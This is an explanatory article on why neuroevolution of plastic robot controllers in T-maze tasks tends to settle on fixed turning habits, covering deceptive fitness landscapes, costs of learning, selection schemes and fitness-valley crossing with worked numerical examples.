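# Deceptive fitness in evolved robot controllers: why selection on performance can reject the steps that lead to learning

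## Robot controllers, fitness scores and deceptive objectives

Neuroevolution produces neural networks by simulated evolution. A program makes many networks, scores each one on a task, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. Roboticists have used this method since the 1990s to create controllers, the networks that turn a robot's sensor readings into actions. Some controllers can learn by changing their connections while the robot runs. For example, a robot that has found a reward on the left can go left again, and switch when the reward moves.

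Robots that learn are surprisingly hard to evolve. Even when their networks are able to learn and a learner would outscore any robot that cannot, evolution tends to produce robots with a fixed habit, such as always turning left whatever reward they find. In *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014) built maze tasks that required memory, communication and learning, and found that selection by score often converged on simple behaviour with none of the three. The usual explanation is that the partial learners from which a full learner would have descended score below robots with a fixed habit and die out. Researchers call a scoring rule with this effect deceptive. The term does not refer to AI systems that deceive people.

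### One generation of neuroevolution

Soltoggio and Jones (2009), in *Novelty of Behaviour as a Basis for the Neuro-evolution*, encoded each controller as a genome, a table of numbers between −1 and 1. Most of these numbers represent connection weights, the multipliers that set how strongly one neuron drives another. The program cubes each of these and multiplies by ten to get the weight, so a gene of 0.5 becomes a weight of 1.25 and a gene of 0.9 becomes 7.29. Cubing favours small weights at the start, and a cut-off at 0.1 removes the weakest connections. Each network can have at most 12 neurons.

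The program next evaluates the network by running it through a lifetime of 200 trials, each one trip through the maze, and adding up the reward. The total is the controller's fitness, and the rule that produces it is the fitness function. Only this total counts. In their textbook chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen (2025) present relying on a total as an advantage over reinforcement learning, which needs a reward signal at every step, because many tasks reveal success or failure only at the end. But the total doesn't show how a controller earned its reward, so one that began to learn in its last fifty trials can have the same fitness as one that had a lucky fixed direction.

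To select among their 800 controllers, Soltoggio and Jones put them in a row and split the row into groups of four, at a new random offset each generation. The highest scorer in each group replaces the other three. A winner can spread only to its neighbours, so a successful design needs many generations to take over the row. They chose this scheme to preserve variety, but it still replaces three quarters of the population every generation, and a controller that scores slightly below the best in its group leaves no copies.

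Finally, the program mutates every gene by adding or subtracting exp(−200*u), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. Nearly all of these changes are negligible. Only about one gene in 87 changes by more than 0.1, though a rare one changes by almost 1. With a probability of 0.02, the program also inserts or deletes a neuron. The new population then goes back to evaluation. A run is a whole experiment, from a fresh population to the last generation. Offspring inherit only the genome, so whatever a controller learned during its 200 trials is lost with it.

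### Networks whose weights change

A static network keeps the weights its genome specified throughout the robot's lifetime, while a plastic network's weights change during that time. Coleman and Blair (2012), in *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks for Online Learning*, warn against treating "plastic" and "adaptive" as synonyms, because a network can adapt without changing any weight. For example, a recurrent network, in which neurons feed back into one another, can hold a memory in its activity.

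The oldest plasticity rule is Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb: a connection grows stronger when the neurons at its two ends are active together. Soltoggio and Jones used a more general version, which Coleman and Blair trace to work by Niv and colleagues in 2002:

$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta\,[A\,o_j o_i + B\,o_j + C\,o_i + D]$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, $\Delta w_{ji}$ is the change in that weight at one step, and $o_j$ and $o_i$ are the outputs of the sending and receiving neurons. *A* scales the Hebbian term, which is the product of the two outputs. *B* scales a term that depends only on the sending neuron, and *C* scales one that depends only on the receiving neuron. *D* is a constant, positive or negative, that doesn't depend on either output; Soltoggio and Jones call it decay. The learning rate η multiplies the whole bracket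 and so sets how fast the weights change. All five numbers are in the genome and evolve with the weights. If η falls to zero, the weights stop changing, so static networks are a special case that evolution can return to at any time.

A plastic network need not learn anything useful. Suppose a connection runs from a sensor that reads 1 at a junction to an output neuron whose positive values mean "right" and negative values mean "left". If η and *A* are positive and the other terms are zero, each right turn raises the weight and each left turn lowers it. Either change makes the robot more certain to turn the same way next time, so the plasticity only entrenches a habit. Soltoggio and Jones show an evolved network whose weight instead swings up and down, so that the robot visits different ends of the maze from trial to trial with no reward involved.

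For learning, reward has to guide the weight changes, but the plasticity rule contains no reward term. The reward sensor is an input neuron, and in these experiments it began with no connections to the rest of the network. Connections had to evolve so that a poor reward changed the next turn and a good one did not. In a later experiment, Soltoggio and Jones added modulatory neurons, whose signal multiplies the weight change and can therefore switch plasticity on and off. This lets reward affect the weights more directly, but the necessary connections still have to evolve.

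The rule used in the small networks of 2009 has since been applied to a much larger one. Another chapter of the textbook, *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simulated four-legged robot for which Najarro and Risi (2020) evolved a separate set of the rule's five numbers for each of 12,288 connections, 61,440 numbers in all. The weights started at random, and the robot developed a working gait within 30 to 80 time steps, even with damage to a leg that had stayed intact throughout evolution. The chapter also describes a 1996 experiment by Floreano and Mondada, in which a physical robot with 27 plastic connections came to steer around walls in fewer than ten cycles of sensing and moving. Both results show that plastic controllers can be evolved. It may matter that in both cases the genome stored rules for changing weights but no weights, so a robot could not inherit a ready-made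 habit as a set of good connections.

### The T-maze

The standard test for a learning controller is the T-maze, which comes from experiments on animals. A T-maze is a corridor that splits into a left and a right arm, with a larger reward in one of them. A double T-maze adds a junction to each arm, making four possible ends. Soltoggio and Jones used the double version, with a reward of 1 at one end and 0.2 at each of the other three.

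Soltoggio and Jones's robot is a simulated agent that can turn left, go straight or turn right. One sensor signals the start of the maze, another a junction, another an end, and a fourth reports the size of the reward. A single output neuron, with values between −1 and 1, chooses the move. The agent turns right if the value is above one third, turns left if it is below minus one third, and otherwise goes straight. It crashes if it turns in a corridor or goes straight at a junction. Soltoggio and Jones kept the agent this simple because they wanted any memory to be in the network. A robot with a body and a position could store information in its position, for instance by hugging one wall. Other versions are less simplified. Coleman and Blair describe one by Risi and Stanley in which the controller gets only five distance readings and a reward signal, and has to detect junctions itself.

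If the large reward always lay in the same place, robots would not need to learn, because the right sequence of turns would evolve into the genome. The experimenters therefore move the reward within a single lifetime, every 50 trials (give or take 15), to another end chosen at random, so no inherited sequence of turns can be right for the whole lifetime. The best policy is to search until the large reward turns up, return to it for as long as it stays, and search again when it has gone.

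By that argument, the best controller must learn, or at least remember, but a controller can still score without learning. A robot that always takes the same route collects the small reward on most trips and the large one whenever it lies at the end of that route. Coleman and Blair note that experimenters in this field have had to design their tasks carefully to keep evolution from getting stuck on fixed behaviour, and they consider this need for tailoring a serious obstacle to wider use.

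### Landscapes, local optima and stepping stones

Researchers usually explain how a search gets stuck by picturing a fitness landscape, where each possible genome is a point on the ground, genomes that differ by a small mutation lie close together, and the height of the ground is the fitness. A third textbook chapter, *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, describes a population that starts out spread across the landscape and gradually gathers around the highest peaks. It may gather too soon, before any member has come near the best peak.

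The simplest controllers in Soltoggio and Jones have a one-dimensional fitness landscape, because only the weight *w* of the connection from the junction sensor to the output matters. This connection is enough for a perfect score in a preliminary task without reward items, where each trip that reached any end without a crash earned 0.2 and a perfect lifetime was worth 40. Leaving noise aside, the output is tanh(*w*), which always lies between −1 and 1. The robot turns only when the output is above 1/3 or below −1/3, which requires *w* to be above about 0.35 or below about −0.35. The landscape therefore has two plateaus of height 40, one at negative weights, where the robot always turns left, and one at positive weights, where it always turns right. Between the plateaus, the robot drives into the wall and scores nothing. Controllers with the maximum score appeared in the first random generation.

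A local optimum is a point from which no small change raises the score, although a higher score exists elsewhere. In the one-weight landscape, nothing is higher than the two plateaus, so a population on either one loses nothing by staying there. Staying becomes a problem when the far side of the trench is higher.

A stepping stone is an intermediate solution from which further small changes can reach the wanted capability. It need not resemble the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and loosens only when the fingers move further in. Another example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. Its users arrived at a convincing skull after 74 generations, by way of pictures that looked like a crescent moon, a comet and a drop of water. Woolley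 and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that when the same algorithm had the skull as its explicit target, it failed in all 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. Scoring pictures by their likeness to a skull gives no credit to intermediates such as the comet. Woolley and Stanley conclude that a fitness function has to reward the intermediates as well as the goal, but this is hard to do because whoever writes the function would need to know the route in advance.

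### Two senses of "deceptive"

The term "deceptive" is older than the robot experiments, and its meaning has changed. David Goldberg defined it in 1987 for genetic algorithms that rely on crossover, the splicing of two parents' genomes. These algorithms should work well when short, high-scoring stretches of genome, known as building blocks, combine into longer stretches that score even higher. A problem is deceptive in Goldberg's sense when good building blocks combine into a genome that is not the best one.

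An invented example with strings of three binary digits shows how this can happen. Suppose 111 scores 10, 000 scores 8, any string with a single 1 scores 6, and any string with two 1s scores 2. Strings that begin with 0 then average 5.5, while those that begin with 1 average 5, and the same holds for the second and third digits. Strings with 0s in any two chosen positions average 7, while those with 1s in both positions average 6. An algorithm that combines the parts with the highest averages will therefore produce 000, even though 111 scores higher.

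Soltoggio and Jones used no crossover, so Goldberg's definition hardly applies to their robots. Lehman and Stanley's looser definition is more relevant to evolved learners. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time, and they acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition. A deceptive objective function, they write, misleads the search "by actively pointing the wrong way." In their view, the problem lies in the objective, and a better search algorithm may not fix it. They propose novelty search, which drops the fitness score and selects controllers that behave differently from earlier ones.

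The looser definition identifies deception by the failure of the search, but searches also fail for other reasons. The encoding may be poor, or the landscape may be flat, so that the score gives the search no direction. In the textbook's clear example of a flat landscape, a robot must switch on a chain of lights and scores nothing until the last one is lit. Specialists also never agreed on how much deception matters. Lehman and Stanley cite two papers from 1992 which argued that the field overrated it, and one from 1991 which concluded that only problems with some deception are hard.

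The claim is more definite for evolved learners, and therefore easier to check. *Born to Learn*, a review by Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017), states that the necessary steps towards adaptive behaviour score lower than more brittle solutions, which do well under the conditions tested but fail when those change. This describes a fitness valley between fixed behaviour and learning. Some of the evidence in the review would fit a flat landscape equally well, where the intermediate steps score the same as fixed behaviour. In a 2007 experiment by Soltoggio and colleagues, fitness jumped after about 1,000 generations, when one network found a way to use the reward signal. According to the review, such jumps are common when learning evolves from scratch. Either landscape would produce a long wait followed by a jump, so telling them apart requires measuring the fitness of the partly evolved learners.

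## Why a partly built learner scores below a fixed habit

In a small enough maze, we can calculate by hand whether partly evolved learners score below a fixed habit, which would put them in a fitness valley, or match it, which would put them on flat ground.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A robot runs 100 trials in a single T-maze, with a large reward worth 1 in one arm and a small reward worth 0.2 in the other. The two rewards swap arms after the first 50 trials. Each controller completes the 100 trials twice, once with the large reward starting on the left and once on the right, and its fitness is the average of the two totals. Every controller except the random one turns left on its first trial, and for now none of them crashes.

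| Controller | Reward starts left | Reward starts right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Turns at random (expected score) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Full learner | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Reversed learner | 21.6 | 20.8 | 21.2 |
| One-way switcher | 99.2 | 59.2 | 79.2 |

The robot that always turns left gets the large reward (1) on 50 trips and the small one (0.2) on the other 50, so it scores 50 + 10 = 60 wherever the large reward starts. A robot that turns at random has an even chance of either reward on every trip, so it also averages 60.

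The full learner returns to the same arm after a large reward and switches after a small one. If the large reward starts on the left, the learner gets the small reward only on trial 51, just after the large one moves, and scores 99 + 0.2 = 99.2. If the large reward starts on the right, the learner also gets the small reward on trial 1 and scores 98.4.

The reversed learner has everything the full learner has, but it leaves an arm after a large reward and stays after a small one. When the large reward starts on the left, the learner collects it once, then moves to the right arm and collects 49 small rewards. On trial 51 the large reward moves to the right arm, so the learner collects it once and goes back to the left for another 49 small ones. Its score is 21.6, from two large rewards and 98 small ones. When the large reward starts on the right, the learner collects it only once in all and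 scores 20.8.

The one-way switcher can change arms after a small reward, but only from left to right. When the larger reward starts on the left, it needs only one switch. When the larger reward starts on the right, it switches after trial 1, does well until trial 50, and is then stuck in the wrong arm for the rest of its life.

Suppose that a whole population always turns left and a mutation produces one of the other controllers. A reversed learner would score 38.8 points less than its neighbours, so a route to learning that passes through it has a valley. A random turner would score the same on average, which makes a plateau. Soltoggio and Jones point out that a random sequence of turns also earns as much as a fixed one in their own maze. The one-way switcher would gain 19.2 points, and the full learner would gain a further 19.6, so that route is a slope that ordinary selection can climb.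 This maze is therefore a trap only if mutation cannot easily reach something like the one-way switcher.

Evolution might well be able to reach a partly built learner. In the one-weight controller described earlier, each small reward would only have to increase the weight. In a full learner, the direction of the change has to depend on which way the robot has just turned.

A robot that turns at random also raises its expected score by making the full learner's response even slightly more often. If a controller makes that response with probability *q* and the opposite response otherwise, its expected score in this maze is 21.2 + 77.6*q*. The reversed learner has *q* = 0, random turning has *q* = 0.5 and the full learner has *q* = 1.

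### When the habit is nearly right

The trap is much worse if the reward seldom moves. Suppose the large reward is in the left arm for 95 of the 100 trials, but moves once to the right arm for five trials and then back. Always turning left now scores 95 + 1 = 96. The full learner loses the first trial after each move and scores 98.4.

The full learner is still the best controller, but it beats the habit by only 2.4 points and loses about one point per crash, because a crashed robot gets no reward. It scores below the habit if it crashes on more than about 2.4% of its trials, or if it never crashes but makes the wrong response more than about 3.2% of the time.

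In general, let *N* be the number of trials, *p* the share of them with the large reward on the habitual side, and *k* the number of trials on which the learner ends up in the wrong arm. The habit loses 0.8 on each of *N*(1 − *p*) trials and the learner loses 0.8 on each of *k* trials. The learner's lead is therefore

$$0.8N(1-p) - 0.8k$$

This is 40 − 1.2 = 38.8 in the first maze and 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 in the second. The learner outscores the habit only if it misses fewer trials. Each time the reward moves away and back, the learner misses two trials, one at each move, however long the reward stays away. If the reward is away for two trials, the learner and the habit tie. If it is away for only one, the learner scores below the habit, which ignores reward altogether.

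Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) write in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* that when learning adds only slightly to an evolved network's fitness, evolution is likely to settle on static rules of thumb, because at first it is easier to raise the score without learning.

When a finished learner scores only slightly above the habit, a partly built one can also score below it. A hesitant learner always returns to the same arm after a large reward but switches after only one in ten small ones. In the first maze it scores about 88, far above the habit's 60. In the second maze, if the large reward moves to the right for five trials halfway through the robot's life, the hesitant learner scores about 93.5 and the habit scores 96. Those five trials give the learner a 41% chance of switching to the right arm. If it switches, the large reward is already back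 on the left or soon will be, and the learner then takes about ten poor trips to return. It would have to switch after roughly 36% of small rewards to beat the habit. A population that evolved from the habit towards learning by gradually raising this probability would therefore score lower before it scored higher.

A learner can be hard to evolve even when it would score far higher than a fixed habit. In Soltoggio and Jones's double maze, a fixed route ends at the large reward a quarter of the time on average, so it earns about 80 points over 200 trials. They calculate that the best possible learner earns 195.2, because it misses only about six trials. The formula gives this learner a lead of 115.2 points, yet they still found such controllers difficult to evolve. The formula compares a finished learner with a fixed habit and does not describe the partly built controllers in between.

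The scores of 96 and 98.4 also don't show how differently the two controllers would cope with a lasting change. If the large reward moved to the right arm for good, the robot that always turns left would score 20 in every later lifetime. The learner would lose one trial and score 99.2. The habit is a brittle solution, since it scored 96 only because the maze happened to suit it. Mutation might eventually turn its descendants into robots that always turn right, but they would be just as brittle.

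### Noisy scores

The scores so far are averages, but selection acts on the score a controller gets when it is tested. Suppose the experimenter saves time by testing each controller for only one lifetime in the first maze, with the starting arm chosen at random. The one-way switcher then scores either 99.2 or 59.2. Half the time it scores just below the habit, although its average is 19.2 points higher.

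In the second maze, the habit always scores exactly 96 points. A full learner that crashes on 2% of trials scores slightly higher on average. It scores about 96.4 with two crashes but below 96 with three or more, which happens in about a third of its lifetimes.

Soltoggio and Jones introduced noise by placing the reward at random, adding 4% noise to the signals in the network, and slightly perturbing the genes each time they built a network from them. Each evaluation consisted of four lifetimes. Averaging over them halves the random spread in a score but takes four times as much computation as a single lifetime.

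Noise can also favour variety. In the first maze, a robot that turns at random scores 64 or more in nearly one lifetime in five, enough to beat a robot that always turns left. This luck may keep robots that vary their turns in the population for a while, although it is not evidence that they can learn.

### The parts of a learner

Soltoggio and Jones treat reward learning as a combination of simpler abilities. They describe exploration as varied behaviour plus learning, and exploitation as unchanging behaviour plus memory. A controller must therefore be able to vary its turns or repeat them, and reward must determine which it does. A network that learns by changing its weights has to vary its actions, sense the reward, store some trace of it, and change the right weights in the right direction.

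**Varying the action** adds nothing to the score in the first maze and lowers it sharply in the second, where random turning scores 60 and the habit 96. It is also harder to evolve than it sounds, because the 4% noise in Soltoggio and Jones's networks was too weak to move the output from a left turn to a right turn across the range of values that cause a crash. The robots that did vary their turns relied on swinging weights instead.

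Sensing the reward is useless unless the robot retains the information until its next choice. It reads the reward at the end of an arm but needs the information at the junction on its next trip. The sensor's scale adds another difficulty. A large reward gives a reading of 1 and a small one a reading of 0.2, so a direct connection has its stronger effect after a large reward, when the robot should carry on as before. The network must somehow make the weaker reading trigger the change.

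Storing a trace doesn't help a robot that has no reward signal to store, and it can do harm. For example, if a feedback loop keeps the output neuron active after a junction, the robot may try to turn in the next corridor and crash.

A robot that changes its weights without the other parts either strengthens a habit or varies its turns regardless of reward. If it has all the other parts but changes its weights in the wrong direction, it is the reversed learner, which does far worse than a robot with none of the parts.

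Even if none of the four parts helps until all are present, they need not appear at once, because a part that is merely useless can survive by luck until another joins it. A harmful part is much less likely to last that long. If all four had to appear together, and each appeared independently in one offspring in a thousand, only one offspring in a trillion would have them all. A population of 800 would need over a billion generations to produce one.

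The last step may also be easier than the earlier ones. The review by Soltoggio and colleagues suggests that once even a weak learning mechanism arises by chance, it gives enough of an advantage for evolution to improve it quickly. The hesitant learner's 88 points in the first maze fit that account, but its 93.5 in the second do not, because a weak mechanism gives an advantage only where the fixed habit leaves enough reward uncollected.

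### The costs of learning in evolutionary theory

The best-known argument about learning and evolution in biology is the opposite one, that learning makes a hard evolutionary search easier. It dates from 1896, when James Mark Baldwin proposed that behaviour animals first had to learn could become inborn in their descendants, without anything learned being inherited directly. This is now called the Baldwin effect.

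Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism had 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a network, and the network was useful only if all 20 connections were set correctly. A gene could fix its connection correctly, fix it incorrectly, or leave it open. Without learning, evolution had to find one combination among about a million, and a nearly correct combination had no advantage over any other wrong one. With learning, an organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections and stopped if it found the right combination. The sooner it found it, the more offspring it had.

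In the starting population of 1,000, half the genes were open and a quarter were wrong, so about three organisms would be expected to have no wrong genes. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, estimates that such an organism with ten open connections would have about eight times as many offspring as one that could not succeed. One with nine open connections would have even more because it would need fewer guesses. Learning therefore let selection favor organisms closer to the solution, which evolution without learning never found.

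Hinton and Nowlan's organisms did not have to evolve a way of learning, because the simulation supplied the guessing, the memory and the ability to recognise success. In the T-maze experiments, evolution has to produce all three. Hinton and Nowlan say in a footnote that the ability to recognise success has to exist before learning can guide evolution.

The solution in their simulation also never changed, so organisms born with the right connections did better than those that had to learn them. Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the original simulation showed only that learning was favoured, because it stopped before the correct connections had become inborn throughout the population. When they ran it further, the fully correct genome took over in 16.7% of runs with learning, leaving no open connections. Without learning, they estimated the chance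 of this at about 9 in 100 million.

They also found that learning can hinder the evolution of the correct genome. If the organisms were allowed too many guesses, those with a few open connections did almost as well as those born correct, so the correct genome took over less often. The best limit for 20 genes was around 256 guesses, well below the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan allowed. If open connections were rare in the starting population, success was less likely with learning than without it.

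Mayley explains the disappearance of learning by its costs. A learner spends energy on the machinery of learning, it wastes time performing badly before it has learned, and it may harm itself by getting things wrong. Mayley writes the fitness of an individual *i* that changes its inborn behaviour *I* to a learned behaviour *J* as

$$F(i) = f(I) + B(I,J) - C(I,J)$$

where *f*(*I*) is the fitness of the inborn behaviour, *B* the benefit of the change and *C* its cost. Learning is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *C*. The formula for the T-maze has the same form. In the second maze, the habit's 96 is the inborn fitness, the four points it misses are the greatest possible benefit, and the two poor trips after the moves cost 1.6. Crashes add to the cost.

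How much these losses matter depends on when the network is scored. If an experimenter scores a network only after training it, its mistakes while learning do not count. T-maze experiments usually add up reward over the whole lifetime, so those mistakes lower the score. Leaving out the first trials after each move would remove the full learner's 1.6-point loss, but it would not help a reversed learner, which gets worse as it learns.

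Mayley adds that learned behaviour can become inborn step by step only if similar behaviours have similar genomes, which Mayley calls neighbourhood correlation. Evolved learners may badly violate this condition. The full and reversed learners could differ by the sign of a single connection, yet they score 98.8 and 21.2 in the first maze.

Learning can slow evolution even when it helps the individual. If the reward always starts on the right and never moves, a static robot that turns left scores 20 and one that turns right scores 100, so selection strongly favors turning right. A learner born turning left corrects itself after one trial and scores 99.2. Among learners, selection against the wrong inborn turn is therefore very weak, and the turn can persist. Mayley named this the hiding effect in a later paper, in 1997.

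In *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff predict how learning affects evolution by dividing an individual's fitness with learning by its fitness without learning. If this ratio is higher for individuals with better genes, learning should speed evolution up, and if it is lower, learning should slow evolution down. Adding the same amount to everyone's fitness therefore slows evolution down. For example, if two individuals have fitnesses of 2 and 4, the better one has twice as many offspring. If learning adds 4 to each, their fitnesses become 6 and 8, and the better one has only a third more offspring.

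Experiments have found that learning can either speed up or slow down evolution. Paenke and colleagues cite neural-network simulations by Keesing and Stork in which some learning sped up evolution but too much slowed it, and experiments by Mery and Kawecki that found both effects in fruit flies. In the simulations of *How learning can change the course of evolution*, inborn aptitude evolved faster when agents could change only their actions, and more slowly when they could also improve the skill itself.

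## How selection removes low-scoring intermediates

In one of the mazes above, a hesitant learner scored about 93.5 points and the fixed habit scored 96. The effect of this 2.5-point gap depends on how the program chooses parents.

### One mutant among ten

Suppose a population has nine robots that always turn left and one mutant, a hesitant learner. The program picks ten parents to produce the next ten robots, and it may pick the same robot more than once. The table shows the mutant's chance of leaving at least one offspring, and the chance for a much worse mutant that scores only 20.

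| Selection scheme | Mutant scores 93.5 | Mutant scores 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional | 64% | 20% |
| Tournaments of two | 10% | 10% |
| Tournaments of three | 1% | 1% |
| Truncation to the top half | 0% | 0% |

Under fitness-proportional selection, each robot's chance of being selected is proportional to its score. The hesitant learner's chance is then only slightly lower than the 65% chance each of its neighbours has.

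Tournament selection draws *k* robots at random and makes the highest scorer a parent. Dang and Lehre (2026), in *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, give the chance that the winner ranks between the fractions γ₁ and γ₂ of the population, counted from the top:

$$\beta(\gamma_1,\gamma_2) = (1-\gamma_1)^k - (1-\gamma_2)^k$$

The mutant fills the last tenth of the ranking, from 0.9 to 1. It wins a tournament of size *k* only if every draw lands on it, which has a probability of 0.1 to the power *k*. With tournaments of two, it has a 1% chance of being chosen as any given parent and about a 10% chance of being chosen at least once among all ten. Its line has only about a 1% chance of lasting two generations. The size of the score gap makes no difference, because a tournament compares scores only by rank.

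Truncation selection keeps only a fixed number of top scorers, so the mutant has no chance of surviving. Soltoggio and Jones's selection within groups of four would also eliminate it.

Elitism means never discarding the best solution found so far. In its strictest form, the program makes one mutated child from one parent and replaces the parent only if the child scores at least as well. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) defines elitist algorithms by enforced truncation, which excludes tournament and fitness-proportional selection because both occasionally select a worse solution over a better one.

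The tournament formula also shows how fast a leading habit spreads. If robots with the habit make up a share *g* of the population, they win a share 1 − (1 − *g*)^*k* of the tournaments. Starting from one robot in 800, with tournaments of two and no mutation, their expected share is 1% after three generations, 47% after nine and 92% after eleven. After thirteen, the expected number of robots without the habit is below one. With tournaments of four, reaching that point takes seven generations.

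Takeover is much slower in Soltoggio and Jones's row of 800 robots, where a block of copies grows by about three robots per generation. Even a block that starts in the middle takes roughly 270 generations to fill the row.

### The four-bit trap

Researchers often study deception with trap functions. A common one scores strings of four binary digits. The string 1111 scores 4, and any other string scores 3 minus its number of ones:

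| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A simple hill climber flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. From 0110, which scores 1, it rejects 0111 and 1110 because both score 0. It accepts 0100 or 0010, which score 2, and then 0000, which scores 3. It stops there because any single flip lowers the score. It can climb to 1111 only from the four strings with three ones. From each of these, all four flips raise the score, but only one leads to 1111. Averaged over all 16 starting strings, the climber reaches 1111 an eighth of the time. With ten such blocks, it would solve all ten about once in a billion attempts.

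Mutation can flip several bits at once, but the chance falls steeply as the number of bits increases. In a string of 40 bits where each bit flips with probability 1/40, about one offspring in 6.4 million has a particular block change from 0000 to 1111 while every other bit stays the same.

*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) analyses a related problem made of deceptive blocks of *k* bits. Plain elitist evolution has to flip all *k* bits of a block together. In a Baldwinian version, each individual improves itself by local search during its lifetime, and the improved score counts as its fitness. This version has no local optima, because a string that is a short search away from the next solved block already receives the higher score. As in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, though, the program supplies the lifetime search, which takes computation. In a Lamarckian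 version, offspring inherit the improvements. The paper's bound on the running time of this version is no better than for plain evolution if each step of local search counts as *n* evaluations, where *n* is the string's length.

### Accepting worse solutions

A search can also leave 0000 by sometimes accepting a lower score. The Metropolis algorithm accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that lowers the score by *d* with probability exp(−α*d*). A larger α makes it less likely to accept such a change.

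On the four-bit trap with α = 1, Metropolis accepts a one-point loss 37% of the time. Flipping one bit at a time, it takes about 101 steps on average to get from 0000 to 1111. The strict elitist, flipping each bit with probability 1/4, takes 256. With α = 2, Metropolis accepts only 14% of one-point losses and takes about 930 steps, so it is slower than the elitist. (Blind guessing would take 16 tries, but only because the space is so small.)

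*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this trade-off. It uses valleys with adjustable length, the number of mutations between the two peaks, and adjustable depth, the drop in score. An elitist has to jump the whole valley in one mutation, so its time grows exponentially with the length. Metropolis walks through the valley, and its time depends mainly on the depth. Accepting losses should therefore help most where a learner needs many small changes that each lower the score only slightly, and least where one change ruins the score, as in the reversed learner.

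How much accepting worse solutions helps varies greatly between problems. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) proves that, on a problem built of deceptive blocks, a broad class of elitist algorithms with one parent and one child needs at least on the order of *n*³ evaluations, and that the Metropolis algorithm is significantly faster. Oliveto and colleagues report only a small gain on a function with a single cliff. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) mentions an earlier result in which dropping elitism helped only in a small middle range, and only with very carefully chosen parameters.

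Dang and Lehre (2026) give the most general results. They classify problems by how sparse their deceptive regions are and how dense their valleys are. Deceptive regions are sparse if a random change from any point is unlikely to land in one. Valleys are dense if each point in them has many neighbours that are also in the valley or better. When deceptive regions are sparse enough and valleys dense enough, suitably tuned algorithms without elitism, including one with tournaments of three, find the optimum in a time that grows polynomially with the string's length. Elitist algorithms need exponential time on some of the same problems. When deceptive regions are too common for the density of the valleys, there are problems that no algorithm can solve efficiently if it learns only from scores.

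These theorems concern strings of bits, so they apply to robot controllers only by analogy. The analogy isn't encouraging, because fixed habits are probably not sparse. In the one-weight controller described earlier, for example, every weight below about −0.35 produces the same left turn.

Elitism also protects good solutions. With tournaments of two in a population of 800, there is a 13.5% chance that no tournament draws the single best robot, which then leaves no offspring. A full learner could be lost this way. *Speciated evolution of oscillatory mass-action chemical reaction networks* shows how much this protection can matter when evolving simulated chemical networks to oscillate. Evolution succeeded in 154 of 700 runs when the best 10% of each species were copied unchanged, but in only seven of 700 when none were. The paper suggests that a few top individuals drive the evolution and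 that it mostly fails when they are lost.

### Crossing a valley in a large population

Population geneticists have calculated how long an asexual population, like most of these robot populations, takes to cross a fitness valley. In the simplest case, an advantageous type is two mutations away and the type in between is less fit. For the robots, the advantageous type would be a full learner, and the type in between would have only part of the learning mechanism.

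Most lines of harmful mutants die out within a few generations. Occasionally one of their members acquires the second mutation before the line is gone, and its descendants take over. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling, because the population as a whole never moves into the valley. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, give the chance *p* that a single intermediate founds a successful line, and the expected number of generations τ until the crossing:

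$$p \approx \frac{-\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2+4\mu_1 s}}{2}, \qquad \tau \approx \frac{1}{N\mu_0\,p}$$

Here *N* is the population size, μ₀ is the rate of mutation from the original type to the intermediate, and μ₁ is the rate from the intermediate to the advantageous type. The intermediate's relative disadvantage is δ, and the final type's relative advantage is *s*. The result assumes that *N*μ₀ is well below 1, *s* is well below 1 but well above 1/*N*, and mutations back to the original type are rare. The population must also be large enough that the intermediate seldom takes over by chance. The result agrees closely with one that Iwasa, Michor and Nowak published in 2004.

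With *N* = 1,000, both mutation rates at 1 in 10,000, a disadvantage of 5% for the intermediate and a final advantage of 10%, a new intermediate appears every ten generations on average. Each has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, so the crossing takes about 50,000 generations. It would take only about 3,000 if the intermediate had no disadvantage.

For a clearly harmful intermediate, *p* is close to μ₁*s*/δ, so doubling the population, either mutation rate, or the final advantage halves the wait, and doubling the disadvantage doubles it. The wait also depends heavily on whether the parts of a learner are harmful or merely useless. A second intermediate with the same 5% disadvantage would make the wait 500 times longer, about 25 million generations. If both intermediates were neutral, the extra step would lengthen the wait only about sixfold, provided the population was large enough.

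Tournament selection makes the disadvantage much larger. In a population of 1,000 with tournaments of two, a lone low-scoring mutant has an expected 0.001 offspring, compared with one for an average robot, so δ is almost 1 even if the mutant's score is only slightly lower. With the other values unchanged, the formula then gives about a million generations. This estimate is rough because tournaments also increase the full learner's advantage and push *s* outside the range where the formula holds.

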